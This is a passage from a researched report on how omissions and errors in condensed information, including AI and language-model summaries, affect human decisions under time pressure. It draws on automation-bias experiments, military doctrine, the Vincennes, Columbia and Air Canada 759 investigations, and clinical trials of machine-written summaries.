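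Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed fewer false instructions, an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the system did not report, and neither the training, the word "Verify" nor a second crew member significantly reduced that number.

The "Verify" prompt failed because it appeared only when the aid issued an instruction, so there was no prompt for events on which the aid was silent. Confidence scores and source links beside each line of a summary have the same limitation, because they can't flag a line that is missing.

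The training's failure is more discouraging, because it told people to watch the gauges even when the aid gave no alert. However, the experiment split 96 crews among three kinds of training, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The second crew member was also busy with multiplication problems, a reasonable approximation of a night shift. Two officers who read the same summary while each handles other work may therefore be little safer than one.

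*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, similarly finds that people become complacent with automated systems when they have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Both experts and novices are susceptible, and simple practice does not overcome this complacency.

### Fluent text, and which text comes first

Language models write smooth paragraphs, whereas a cockpit alarm displays only a few words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested whether such prose changes what people do. The study asked 320 people to judge from a table of facts whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw a written explanation of it. The explanations made people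 follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their accuracy.

The effect was small, and an explanation of a prediction is not a summary. But the participants had all the facts on the screen and learned after every answer whether they were right, while a commander reading a well-written summary has neither advantage.

The order in which people read a summary and its sources also matters. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 278 people and four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and then the other. After each step they rated the product on a five-point scale. The researchers edited the summaries to create a positive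 and a negative one for each product, and the summary and the reviews sometimes disagreed.

Summaries had far more influence when people read them before the reviews. The statistical model of Wang and colleagues implies that a summary shifted people's attitude toward the product by about 0.9 points when they read it first and about 0.4 points when they read it second. The reviews had much the same influence in either position. When the summary and reviews disagreed, people moved more toward the reviews, so having both made them more skeptical of the summary. People always read one after the other, so the study doesn't show what would happen if they saw both side by side.

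People also underestimated the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 percent of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28 percent. A headquarters that asks its officers how much they depend on summaries should expect them to underestimate it.

This experiment was about shopping, with no time pressure and nothing at stake, and the researchers changed the tone of the summaries without hiding a vital fact. One result suggests that the danger for a convoy could be smaller than the averages imply. Among summaries that came first, negative ones shifted attitudes by about 1.5 points and positive ones by only 0.3, and a summary that omits a closed bridge is wrongly reassuring, which makes it more like the positive ones. But everyone in the experiment went on to read the reviews, which could correct a mistaken first impression,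 whereas a commander with ten minutes reads the summary first and may never open the reports.

### What still helps in ten minutes

Readers do sometimes discount incomplete information. When Wang and colleagues asked people whether they had all the information they needed, 89.3 percent said yes if the summary and reviews agreed, but only 80.6 percent did when the two conflicted. Some who had seen only positive reviews asked for negative ones. One participant pointed out that someone who knows little about cameras cannot feel well informed, however good the reviews look. A direct question and a visible conflict both got people to think about what they lacked, although most were still satisfied.

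Under time pressure, experience is the most likely aid to noticing what a summary omits, because it takes no extra time, but it is uneven. A commander who lost half a night at a weak bridge last week will probably ask about bridges whether or not the summary mentions them. That lesson may fade, however. Slovic and colleagues cite research in which sales of earthquake insurance rose sharply after an earthquake, then fell steadily as memories faded. Armies and hospitals also rotate their staff, so the person on duty may not be the one who learned the lesson.

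Comparison and prompting can work in ten minutes only if somebody has prepared them beforehand. A commander who has to invent the right questions while reading must rely on what comes to mind, and that failed in the fault-tree experiments. A card with the question "Can every bridge on this route carry our heaviest vehicle?" takes a few seconds to read. If the summary omits the answer, the commander is left with an unanswered question, which is much easier to notice than a missing line. This works whether the fact was lost in the summarizer, in the log or on the operations officer's slide.

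Reading the original texts was the most effective remedy in the shopping experiment, but it is also the one that time pressure restricts most. The commander cannot read all sixty reports in ten minutes, so he or she has to choose some without knowing what is missing from the summary. Other duties also take up some of those ten minutes, and the 2010 review found complacency when people had such competing demands.

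## How commanders and crews use condensed information

An experienced commander with ten minutes to choose a route will probably read the summary, recognize the kind of situation it describes and give an order that has worked in such situations before, without comparing routes. Experienced people often decide well this way, but they base the decision on a few facts, so losing one of them can change the result.

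### Deciding by recognition

The psychologist Gary Klein developed this account in the 1980s from interviews with fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco asked 26 of them about difficult fires and identified 156 decision points. The officers had compared options at fewer than 12 percent of these points. At more than 80 percent, they had recognized a familiar kind of situation and done what usually works in it.

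Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. The table applies it to the convoy whose summary omits the closed bridge.

| Step | What an experienced person does | What the convoy commander does |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | Notices a few telling features | Reads of a quiet road, dry weather and no enemy contact |
| Match | Recognizes a familiar kind of situation, and with it a goal, a usual action and some expectations | Recognizes an ordinary night run, for which the short route is usual |
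| Mental simulation | Imagines the action to see where it might fail | Pictures the trucks crossing the bridge, as they did last week |
| Action | Acts if the plan works in imagination, and otherwise changes it or tries another | Orders the convoy onto the short route |

Commanders mentally simulate a plan to catch mistakes, but they can only use the facts they have. This commander would catch the mistake if they knew the bridge was closed. Because they remember it as open, they imagine it that way, and the plan seems to work.

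Commanders can also catch a mistake when events don't match their expectations. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant who led his crew into a house to fight what looked like a kitchen fire. Water had little effect on it, the living room was hotter than it should have been, and the fire was oddly quiet. He ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about.

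Like the convoy commander, he lacked the decisive fact, but he was standing in the room and could feel that something did not fit. A summary might well have read "kitchen fire, crew applying water". That matches what the crew believed but omits the heat and the quiet, which were his only warnings. A summarizer that keeps the main themes and drops the odd details can remove the details an expert would use to notice a wrong match.

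Klein's evidence has limits. Officers who describe a fire afterwards may remember their thinking as tidier than it was. Recognition is also only as reliable as the experience behind it. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long been more skeptical of expert intuition, agreed that it should be trusted only when the situation offers regular cues and people have had the chance to learn them from feedback. Commanders get little feedback about omissions. If the summary leaves out a weak bridge and the trucks happen to get across, nobody learns of the omission.

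### What people drop when time runs short

John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied time pressure in 1988 by having students choose among gambles on a computer. Boxes hid the payoffs and probabilities until a student moved the pointer over them, so the researchers could record what each student looked at, for how long and in what order. With 25 seconds per choice, students sped up and began to skip less important items. With 15 seconds, they sped up further, skipped more and tended to switch from working through one gamble at a time to comparing all the gambles on one feature, then on another.

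Starting with the most important feature is often sensible when time is short. In the same team's computer simulations, a simple rule that did this could beat an attempt to weigh everything if that attempt ran out of time. The danger is choosing the wrong feature. A commander with an hour might read everything about each route. With ten minutes, the same commander might ask only which route has the least enemy activity, and the answer would not reveal a closed bridge.

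A commander can read all of a six-line summary, which reduces the need for such shortcuts. The staff exercise described in Small Wars Journal included 20-page summaries. Readers will still skip parts of a summary that long, and each may skip different parts.

Time pressure also changes how people weigh what they read. Peter Wright had students judge cars in a 1974 experiment, and those in a hurry gave more weight to unfavorable facts. A hurried commander who read "bridge closed to heavy vehicles" would therefore probably take it seriously, which would help the convoy. But the same tendency makes the omission more harmful, because the summary has dropped the kind of fact a hurried reader relies on most. The students choosing cars and gambles had little at stake and no training for the task, however, so these experiments are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size.

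### How armed forces decide what to leave out

Armies condensed information long before they had language models, and they have rules for doing it. US Army commanders list their critical information requirements, which are the facts they need for decisions they expect to make. Some concern the enemy and the surroundings, such as "Which bridges on the route can carry our heaviest vehicle?" Others concern the commander's own forces, such as "How many trucks are fit to drive?" Under Army doctrine, commanders should keep the list short, and staffs should report an answer as soon as they have it.

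The list establishes which information is important before the reports arrive, and it makes someone responsible for finding each answer. If the convoy commander had included the question about the bridge, an officer would have been looking for the engineers' report. Like any fixed set of questions, the list omits whatever nobody thought to ask, and staff who have learned to watch for the listed items may pay less attention to anything else.

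Army writing rules also tell officers to put the main point first, which soldiers call "bottom line up front". A commander who is interrupted after reading one sentence then has at least the conclusion, but may act on it without seeing the doubts further down. It is safer to write "Short route recommended; bridge not confirmed since midnight" than to write "Short route recommended" and leave the warning until the fourth paragraph.

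Staff officers do the rest of the condensing by judgment. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, describe the Army's planning process as a deliberate series of filters. Staffs pick out the critical information when a mission arrives, ask for selected material as they compare plans, and put only the essential tasks into the final order. Matei and Reed defend this filtering by citing research in which decisions improved with more information up to a point and then got worse. They argue that much information should flow up from the field and little should flow back down.

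According to Matei and Reed, command posts make meaningful use of only a small fraction of the data they take in, and planners copy figures by hand between spreadsheets and documents, which adds errors and delay. The Army War College team writes in War Room that much of the information needed for planning is hard to reach because of layers of policy, security controls and separate systems. A briefing may therefore omit a fact because the staff officer who wrote it had no access to the system where that fact was stored.

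Matei and Reed want AI to take over much of the condensing. Their article opens with an intelligence officer in Ukraine who gets a single alert about a suspected armored column. Heat signatures suggest soldiers on foot, and the software suggests an artillery staging point. The officer requests a strike without looking at the full video or the underlying reports. Matei and Reed present this as good practice, which it may be when the alert is right, though they also warn about automation bias. But the research they cite on overload concerns how much information people should get. The officer in the ravine case and the convoy commander could both have the ideal amount and still lack the one fact that mattered.

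### Three cases

Official investigators have examined several disasters and near misses in which people acted on condensed information. The three cases below occurred on a warship, at a space agency and on an airliner. None involved a language model, so they are not evidence of how often such models err. They are useful because investigators could compare what people were told with what was on record at the time. Each account covers what the condensed information lacked or got wrong, who had the missing fact and how long there was to check.

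### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship was fighting small Iranian gunboats at the time, and one of its guns had jammed. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the seven minutes of the flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

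Captain Will Rogers and his senior officers followed events on four large screens. These showed each aircraft as a symbol with its course and speed, and an operator could add a label of up to 24 characters. The screens could not show altitude as it changed. Somebody had to read that from a smaller display on an individual console, and Rogers normally left those displays to operators who were better trained to read them.

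This aircraft's label, "F-14", came from a brief radio signal of a type used by military aircraft. The operator who picked it up had left his equipment pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds after the Airbus took off, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground there. The label on the screen did not show that it rested on such weak evidence. Rogers's superior, an admiral on another ship, approved the plan to fire if the aircraft did not turn away, though he told Rogers to warn it first. He had no way to check the identification, so his approval added no new evidence.

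The display also drew the civilian air corridor, which was 20 miles wide, as a single line. The Airbus was well inside the corridor, about three nautical miles from its center, but Rogers counted the distance from that line as a sign that the aircraft might not be an airliner.

One officer saw that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The officer had reported his conclusion without mentioning the climb that supported it, which is a small example of uncertainty absorption.

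In the last minute, another operator began to report that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's computer showed it climbing through 12,000 feet. Investigators never fully explained the error. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought the operator might have misread his display, or called out only the decreasing distance, which others mistook for altitude. Navy medical staff suggested that stress and a firm belief that the aircraft was an F-14 had led him to distort the data without realizing it. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed the report on as fact without checking the console in front of him, which showed the correct altitude. He said afterwards that he "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues.

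The missing fact was therefore available aboard the Vincennes. On the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members thought the aircraft was a regular civilian flight and said they had told their tactical officer, who did not remember being told. The captain of the Sides judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He used some of that time well. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited, because the ship had not detected the radar signals he expected from an attacker. In Klein's terms, the failed expectation made him doubt the match. A report that the aircraft was descending then seemed to resolve his doubt. The report came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided, but that was enough time to read an altitude, which takes a few seconds.

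The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one item would have settled the issue, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Nobody can test this, but Fogarty and Crist seem closer to the truth. Fogarty wrote in his report that altitude is one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, yet the captain's screen did not show it.

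All three men belonged to the military whose conduct they were judging, and they cleared Rogers of blame. Their account of the data is more persuasive than their verdict because it contradicts the crew's testimony. For example, several people remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the ship's written report that day gave the same figure. According to the tapes, the aircraft was at that height while it was falling, 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

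Fogarty and Crowe both recommended changing the display. Fogarty wanted an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted captains to have a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

### Columbia, 2003

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Hot gas entered the wing through the damage when the shuttle returned on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

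NASA engineers knew about the foam strike by the next day. They estimated the damage with a model called Crater, then briefed a manager on January 24. Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of information, later analyzed one of their slides for the accident investigators. Its title suggested that test data gave a margin of safety. A lowest-level bullet point near the bottom gave the foam's volume as about 1,920 cubic inches and the volume of the test pieces as 3, which means the foam was about 640 times as large as the pieces tested.

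The manager then told the mission's leaders in a short oral summary that the heat-resistant tiles might be damaged but that the analysis did not indicate a burn-through. The leaders concluded that the strike was no danger to the flight. The oral summary omitted the fact that undermined the analysis, which had been on the slide, though hardly anyone would have noticed it there.

Foam loss was also a familiar pattern to the leaders. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam had come off in 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and each safe landing made it seem more normal. Engineers had treated foam loss as dangerous early in the program, but by 2003 managers saw it mainly as a repair job between flights.

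NASA's labels made this easier. "No safety-of-flight issue" officially meant a known and understood threat that did not endanger the crew or vehicle. After a large piece of foam came off in 1992, one office closed its inquiry with similar wording, while another called the same event an "accepted flight risk". The board found that NASA still did not understand why the foam came off. A manager who read either label would learn that colleagues had dealt with the problem, but not that its cause was unknown.

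Recent events should have cast doubt on the pattern. Three months before Columbia's launch, foam from the same part of the tank had damaged a booster on another shuttle. Managers ordered a study of the cause but let its deadline slip until after Columbia's planned return. No one noticed two earlier losses of foam from that spot until the board had NASA go through its old pictures.

It is harder to say who had the missing fact here than in the Vincennes case. The engineers knew how uncertain their analysis was, but nobody knew the state of the wing because nobody had looked at it. Pictures from military cameras might have shown the damage. The board counted three requests for such pictures by NASA engineers or managers and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to part of its report reproduced by Spaceflight Now. A better summary could have made clear that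 the analysis was too weak to replace a photograph, though it could not have included the hole in the wing.

NASA had plenty of time to check. Columbia stayed in orbit for 15 days after the engineers learned of the strike, and for eight after the briefing. The board also described a repair or rescue that might have saved the crew. A need to decide within minutes therefore cannot explain this failure, although the board blamed pressure to keep the shuttle program on schedule. People can rely on a summary as heavily when they have two weeks to decide as when they have two minutes, if it presents the matter as settled.

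### Air Canada Flight 759, 2017

Shortly before midnight on July 7, 2017, the pilots of Air Canada Flight 759 were about to land at San Francisco on runway 28R, the right-hand of two parallel runways. The left-hand runway, 28L, was closed for construction and its lights were off. The pilots had been informed of the closure twice in writing, but they mistook 28R for 28L, and so mistook the taxiway to the right of 28R for their runway. Four airliners were waiting on the taxiway. The pilots broke off the landing, but their plane got as low as 60 feet and passed over the second airliner with only 10 to 20 feet to spare. Nobody was hurt.

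*Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* (2018), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how the pilots received news of the closure. Before departure, they were given a 27-page package with the route, the weather and official notices. The closure was on page 8, in bold type with a red "NEW" beside it, but it was among many other notices, and people remember the middle of a list less well than its ends. In flight, the pilots received a 14-line airport message, all in capitals, in which the closure ran from the end of line 8 to the start of line 9. Both pilots remembered reviewing this message, but neither remembered the closure in it.

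Both texts were faithful and complete by the usual measures, and a checker looking for the closure would have found it in each. The pilots still flew as if they had never read it, so including a fact does not guarantee that the reader will remember it when it matters.

The closure also became more important after the pilots first read about it. The captain said in a later interview that they had discussed it at the gate but had not dwelt on it, because they expected to land before it began. But they were scheduled to arrive three minutes after it began, and the flight then left the gate 30 minutes late. Nothing prompted them to reread page 8. Similarly, a summary that rightly gives a bridge little space at 22:00 may be dangerous at 04:00, when heavier trucks join the convoy.

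The pilots also had to work out what the closure would look like from the cockpit. The notice correctly stated that runway 28L was closed, but not that they would see only one lit runway, with the lights of a taxiway to its right. The pilots of a Delta flight that landed four minutes earlier knew about the closure and were still unsure which lights marked the runway. They confirmed their position using instrument guidance.

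The Air Canada pilots did not have that guidance because of another line that was easy to miss. Their landing procedure required them to enter a radio frequency by hand, which no other approach in the airline's database for that aircraft required. The instruction was in the middle of a paragraph on the second page of the chart. The first officer missed it, and the captain did not notice. The first officer told investigators that he used to circle important items on paper. The airline had recently moved its flight packages to tablets, which did not yet let him do so.

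Once the pilots had mistaken the taxiway for their runway, they explained away signs of the error. They remembered seeing green lights along its center, although a runway's center lights are white. They had even more trouble noticing what was missing, such as a runway's approach lights. The NTSB attributes this partly to the fact that omissions are generally hard to detect.

At 300 feet, the pilots asked the controller about lights across the runway. The controller checked and told them that nobody else was on 28R. This was true, but it made things worse for a few seconds because the pilots were looking at a different surface. An accurate answer can mislead someone who already misunderstands the situation. Fortunately, the answer also conflicted with what the pilots could see. They started to break off the landing 13 seconds after the controller began to reply, around the time that other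 crews turned on their lights and radioed warnings. The airliner took another three seconds to stop sinking and begin to climb.

The pilots had about 35 minutes between receiving the airport message and reaching the taxiway. Fatigue probably made them less likely to use that time well. It was almost 3 a.m. by their body clocks, and the captain had been awake for more than 19 hours. Later flights had recorded over the cockpit audio, so investigators could not determine what the pilots had discussed or what had distracted them.

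Nine other flights landed normally using the same approach after the runway closed that night. Their crews may have had clearer briefings, more rest or better instrument guidance, but their success means the buried notice was not enough to cause the error by itself. The NTSB still found that other pilots had similar complaints about the layout of flight information, and it recommended that human performance experts find better ways to present it.

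### Enough time for the right check

In all three cases, there was time to make one check that could have exposed the error or at least raised a serious doubt.

| Case | Time left | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent | Read the altitude on the nearest console |
| Columbia | 15 days after engineers learned of the strike | Photograph the wing |
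| Air Canada 759 | About 35 minutes after the airport message arrived | Reread 14 lines of text |

The table makes the decisions look easier than they were, because it lists only the checks that mattered. Baruch Fischhoff, who later worked on the fault-tree experiments, showed in 1975 that people judge an outcome to have been more likely when they know it happened. Investigators know the outcome and work back to the fact that would have prevented it, but the people involved had to pick that fact out of everything else they knew. Investigators also rarely study the many flights and patrols in which a summary left out something important and nothing went wrong.

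Rogers, for instance, recalled 16 considerations behind his decision to fire. If checking each had taken five seconds, checking them all would have taken 80 seconds, and Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide. Rogers had time to check the altitude, but he or his adviser would have had to know to choose it over the other 15. Likewise, the convoy commander has time to call the engineers about the bridge, but not to call about everything in 60 reports.

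## What happens when people decide from machine summaries

Few experiments have recorded what people decided after reading machine summaries. In most of those, people did at least as well with condensed information as without it. There is good evidence that wrong advice from software can mislead people. There is much less evidence on how missing facts affect decisions, and the best of it predates language models.

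### Graphs and texts in intensive care

In neonatal intensive care, monitors record a baby's heart rate, temperature, blood pressure and blood gases, and staff usually see the readings as line graphs. *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data* (Law, Freer and colleagues, 2005) tested whether written summaries would work better. Forty nurses and doctors looked at records covering about 40 minutes each, half shown as graphs and half as text written by human experts, and picked suitable actions from a list of 18. They picked more of the right actions with the text and took no longer. Most of them still said they preferred the graphs, so staff preference would have been a poor guide to which display to use.

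Some of those texts took hours to write, which made them useless on a busy ward. The BabyTalk project therefore built BT-45, software that writes such summaries automatically. *Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* describes how BT-45 combines signal analysis, medical reasoning and language generation. The software, which is not a language model, detects patterns such as spikes, groups related events, uses rules about medical importance to select events and turns those into sentences.

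Van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, tested 35 doctors and nurses at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh. Each person judged 24 real cases, eight from graphs, eight from texts written by experienced clinicians and eight from texts written by the BT-45 software. The researchers did not tell them that software had written some of the texts. The score for each case was the share of appropriate actions the person chose minus the share of inappropriate ones. Someone who chose one of two appropriate actions and two of 13 inappropriate ones would score 1/2 − 2/13, or 0.35.

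Participants scored an average of 0.39 with the clinicians' texts, 0.34 with BT-45's and 0.33 with the graphs. The software's texts therefore worked about as well as the graphs, which the staff used every day. The overall difference among the three formats narrowly missed statistical significance, but the clinicians' texts beat each of the others in direct comparisons. Junior nurses had the most trouble with the software, scoring 0.28 with its texts and 0.43 with the clinicians'. Senior nurses scored 0.41 and 0.42. Experience may have helped the senior nurses fill gaps, but with eight or nine people in each group, the difference between junior and senior nurses could easily be chance.

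The scoring may have favored the human texts. The three clinicians who wrote them also decided in advance which actions were appropriate, so they may have unintentionally included details that pointed to their own answers. The limit of three minutes per case was also less demanding than it sounds. The researchers set it to keep the sessions short, and staff ran out of time in only 10 of 840 trials.

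### What the software left out

Ehud Reiter helped develop BT-45 before making the complaint about neglected omissions that appears earlier in this report. In *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation*, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues (2008) sorted the scores by the main action each case called for.

| Main action needed | Score with clinicians' text | Score with BT-45's text |
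|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Do nothing | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Remove breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Adjust air pressure (CPAP) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Clear airway by suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

BT-45's texts did about as well as the clinicians' in five kinds of case and clearly worse in three. The largest gap was in cases where a sensor needed attention. BT-45's rules gave little importance to readings classed as sensor faults, so its texts tended to leave them out. In one case, the oxygen reading jumped to an implausibly high 19 kilopascals while staff were trying to insert a line into a vein. The clinicians' text reported the jump and several faulty readings from another sensor. BT-45's text mentioned one smaller spike and no faults, which gave the reader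 little reason to check the equipment.

This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring how an omission affects a decision. The evidence is rough because each of the two scores for equipment cases comes from about 35 decisions about three babies. The texts also differed in length and structure, so the omitted faults may not explain the whole difference between the scores.

Reiter and colleagues think BT-45 was right to ignore faulty readings when a baby needed treatment, because such readings are then a distraction. They suggest that the software could make its own diagnosis first and then decide what to report, but they are unsure whether this is feasible or desirable. A convoy summarizer also lacks the context to decide what to report if nobody tells it which vehicles are going.

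Some of BT-45's omissions were easy to notice. In one text, blood oxygen "suddenly decreased to 8.1" and then "suddenly decreased to 9.3", because the software had left out the rise in between. Staff complained that this made no sense. A language model would probably have written a smoother passage, and readers would have lost the clue that something was missing.

Missing facts were only part of the problem with BT-45's texts. They covered quite different events from the clinicians' texts, but the amount of overlap did not predict how much worse staff did with the software's version. Reiter and colleagues also compared the texts' structure, and concluded that simple measures of content and structure are poor predictors of how useful a text is. They learned more by reading the texts closely, and traced many of the software's problems to the lack of a connected story. In one case, the clinicians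 wrote that a baby was warm centrally while the temperature at his toes drifted down. BT-45 gave nearly the same information, but reported the two temperatures separately.

A recent trial also suggests that presentation can matter more than the amount of information. In *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes*, Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues (2026) found that physicians wrote better case summaries and care plans for complex patients when they had summarized and visualized information, but not when they had more clinical notes. This result is encouraging for a commander who cannot read sixty reports, but only if the summary includes the report about the bridge.

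### Fifty articles in thirty minutes

The German experiment by Nitzl and colleagues is the closest military test. Twenty-nine soldiers aged 20 to 33 had to brief a military leader on the 2017 sarin attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, and the American missile strike that followed, using 50 news articles. About a third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were irrelevant but contained the same keywords.

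Fourteen soldiers had an AI tool that used the articles to answer questions, summarized each article and tagged names, places and dates. The other fifteen had an ordinary keyword search and saw the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary. Everyone had 25 minutes to answer questions, citing a source for each answer, then five more to judge how likely various statements were.

The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 on average, and those without it scored 11.5. Nitzl and colleagues based the scoring on the answers of seven experienced analysts, who had no time limit and took almost four hours on average. The soldiers with AI also gave probability judgments closer to the analysts'.

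The gains were clearest on questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the town or how many people the gas had injured. On questions that needed an argument, the AI group had no statistically significant advantage. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the tool becomes less useful as information gets more complex and ambiguous. That may be right, but the AI group was slightly ahead on those questions too, and an experiment with 29 people can easily miss a modest benefit. Several of the harder questions also came late in the session, when both groups were running out of time.

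The AI tool did not make the soldiers more confident. Confidence on a three-point scale averaged 2.0 for soldiers across both groups and 2.4 for analysts. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that the soldiers knew they had not had time to examine every source. If so, their doubt was healthy, and a commander with a polished six-line summary might not feel it.

Two of the questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American strike, and the right answer was "None". The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without poison gas, and an acceptable answer was "Nothing". The AI search got both wrong. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the model always finds some passage that could serve as an answer. If a commander asked such a tool who had inspected a bridge since midnight, and nobody had, it might name a patrol that only drove past.

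Every soldier in the AI group had all three functions, so there is no way to tell how much of the benefit came from the summaries. In a questionnaire afterwards, the soldiers rated the summaries 4.2 out of 5, the search 3.4 and the tagging 3.1. But these ratings are weak evidence of which function helped most, since the neonatal staff preferred the display that served them worse. The search may well have contributed most, because the largest gains were on the kind of question it could answer directly.

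The summaries also kept between a third and a half of each article, a compression ratio of between 2 and 3, compared with 67 for the convoy summary. Most of the shortening came from cutting parts of sentences, because earlier versions that reworded the text had added too much outside knowledge. The soldiers could also open any article they wanted.

One of the four authors works at Aleph Alpha, a German company that develops language models. The article calls the tool proprietary without naming its maker, and declares no conflict of interest, so it is unclear whether he had a commercial stake in the result.

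### Two minutes to treat a child

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested decisions under more realistic time pressure. They recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six American health systems and showed them 12 simulated cases based on injured children. For each child, a voice read out the ambulance report and the examination findings, which took about a minute and a half. The clinicians then had 30 more seconds to decide whether the child needed treatments such as a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

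In some cases, a display collected the spoken findings and highlighted the abnormal ones. In others, it also recommended whether to give a transfusion and whether to perform brain surgery, after the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes, and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

Without support, the clinicians got slightly more than half of the decisions right, partly because the researchers had picked difficult cases. With the display alone, the odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times as high, but that increase could be due to chance. With the display and recommendations, the odds were 1.80 times as high, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of support was also not significant, so the results don't show that collecting the findings is useless without advice. Neither kind of support slowed the clinicians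 down.

In about half of all decisions, participants had chosen an answer before hearing any of the examination findings, and they later changed only 11 percent of their first answers. This resembles the quick recognition that Klein found among fireground commanders. A warning on the last line of a summary may therefore come after readers have decided.

Wrong recommendations misled the clinicians less often than one might expect. In 71 instances, a wrong recommendation appeared while the clinicians were still working on the case, and they gave the wrong answer in 34 of them. In 26 of those 34, they had already chosen that answer before the recommendation appeared. In two they switched from right to wrong, and in six they gave their first answer after seeing the recommendation. The wrong recommendations could therefore have caused errors in at most eight of the 71 decisions, or 11 percent.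 By comparison, the students in Skitka's flight simulator followed 65 percent of their aid's false instructions.

Expertise surely explains part of the difference, and timing may explain some of the rest. Correct recommendations that arrived at the end didn't change many minds either. Clinicians kept a wrong answer after seeing a correct recommendation in 51 instances, and changed a wrong answer to the right one in only 15.

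Mastrianni and colleagues cite two earlier experiments on people without special training that fit this pattern. In one, people saw the software's prediction first, and those with less time were less likely to depart from it when it was wrong. In the other, people decided first, and those with less time were less likely to change their minds when the software's prediction differed from theirs. In both cases, time pressure made people more likely to keep the first answer, whether it was the software's or their own. The convoy commander starts with the summary, so time pressure could make the commander less likely to depart from it when it is wrong.

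The injured-children experiment did not test omissions. The display was never the clinicians' only source, because they also heard the findings. One surgical resident worried that such a display could emphasize the wrong information or draw attention away from information it left out.

### When the stakes are higher

Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested whether people check a machine's work more carefully when more is at stake. In the study, 52 online workers diagnosed an invented bone disease from images of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with advice from software that was wrong on 12 of 40 images. One group read that the disease was mild, and its members could earn a bonus of £1.50. The other group read that the disease was life-threatening, and its members could lose a bonus of £4.50.

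The high-stakes group took longer over each image when it had the software's advice, but it was no more accurate, and it ended up with the wrong diagnosis more often when the advice was wrong. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer that the software contradicted, but this was not so in the high-stakes group. Johnson describes the high-stakes group as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. But his estimates imply almost no relationship for that group, since multiplying the odds ratio for extra time (3.09) by the ratio for its interaction with high stakes (0.32) gives 0.99.

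The stakes may not have caused the difference. Both groups gave the task the same median rating for importance. The high-stakes group also had to get 90 percent right to keep its whole bonus, against 75 percent for the other group, and the harder target may have made people doubt themselves. The task had no tight deadline and involved no real patient. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that officers will catch a summarizer's errors simply because the errors could kill someone.

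Wrong advice also affected physicians who had studied AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on the subject. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial could not test whether the course helped, but the result suggests that 20 hours of training is not enough to keep wrong advice from affecting physicians.

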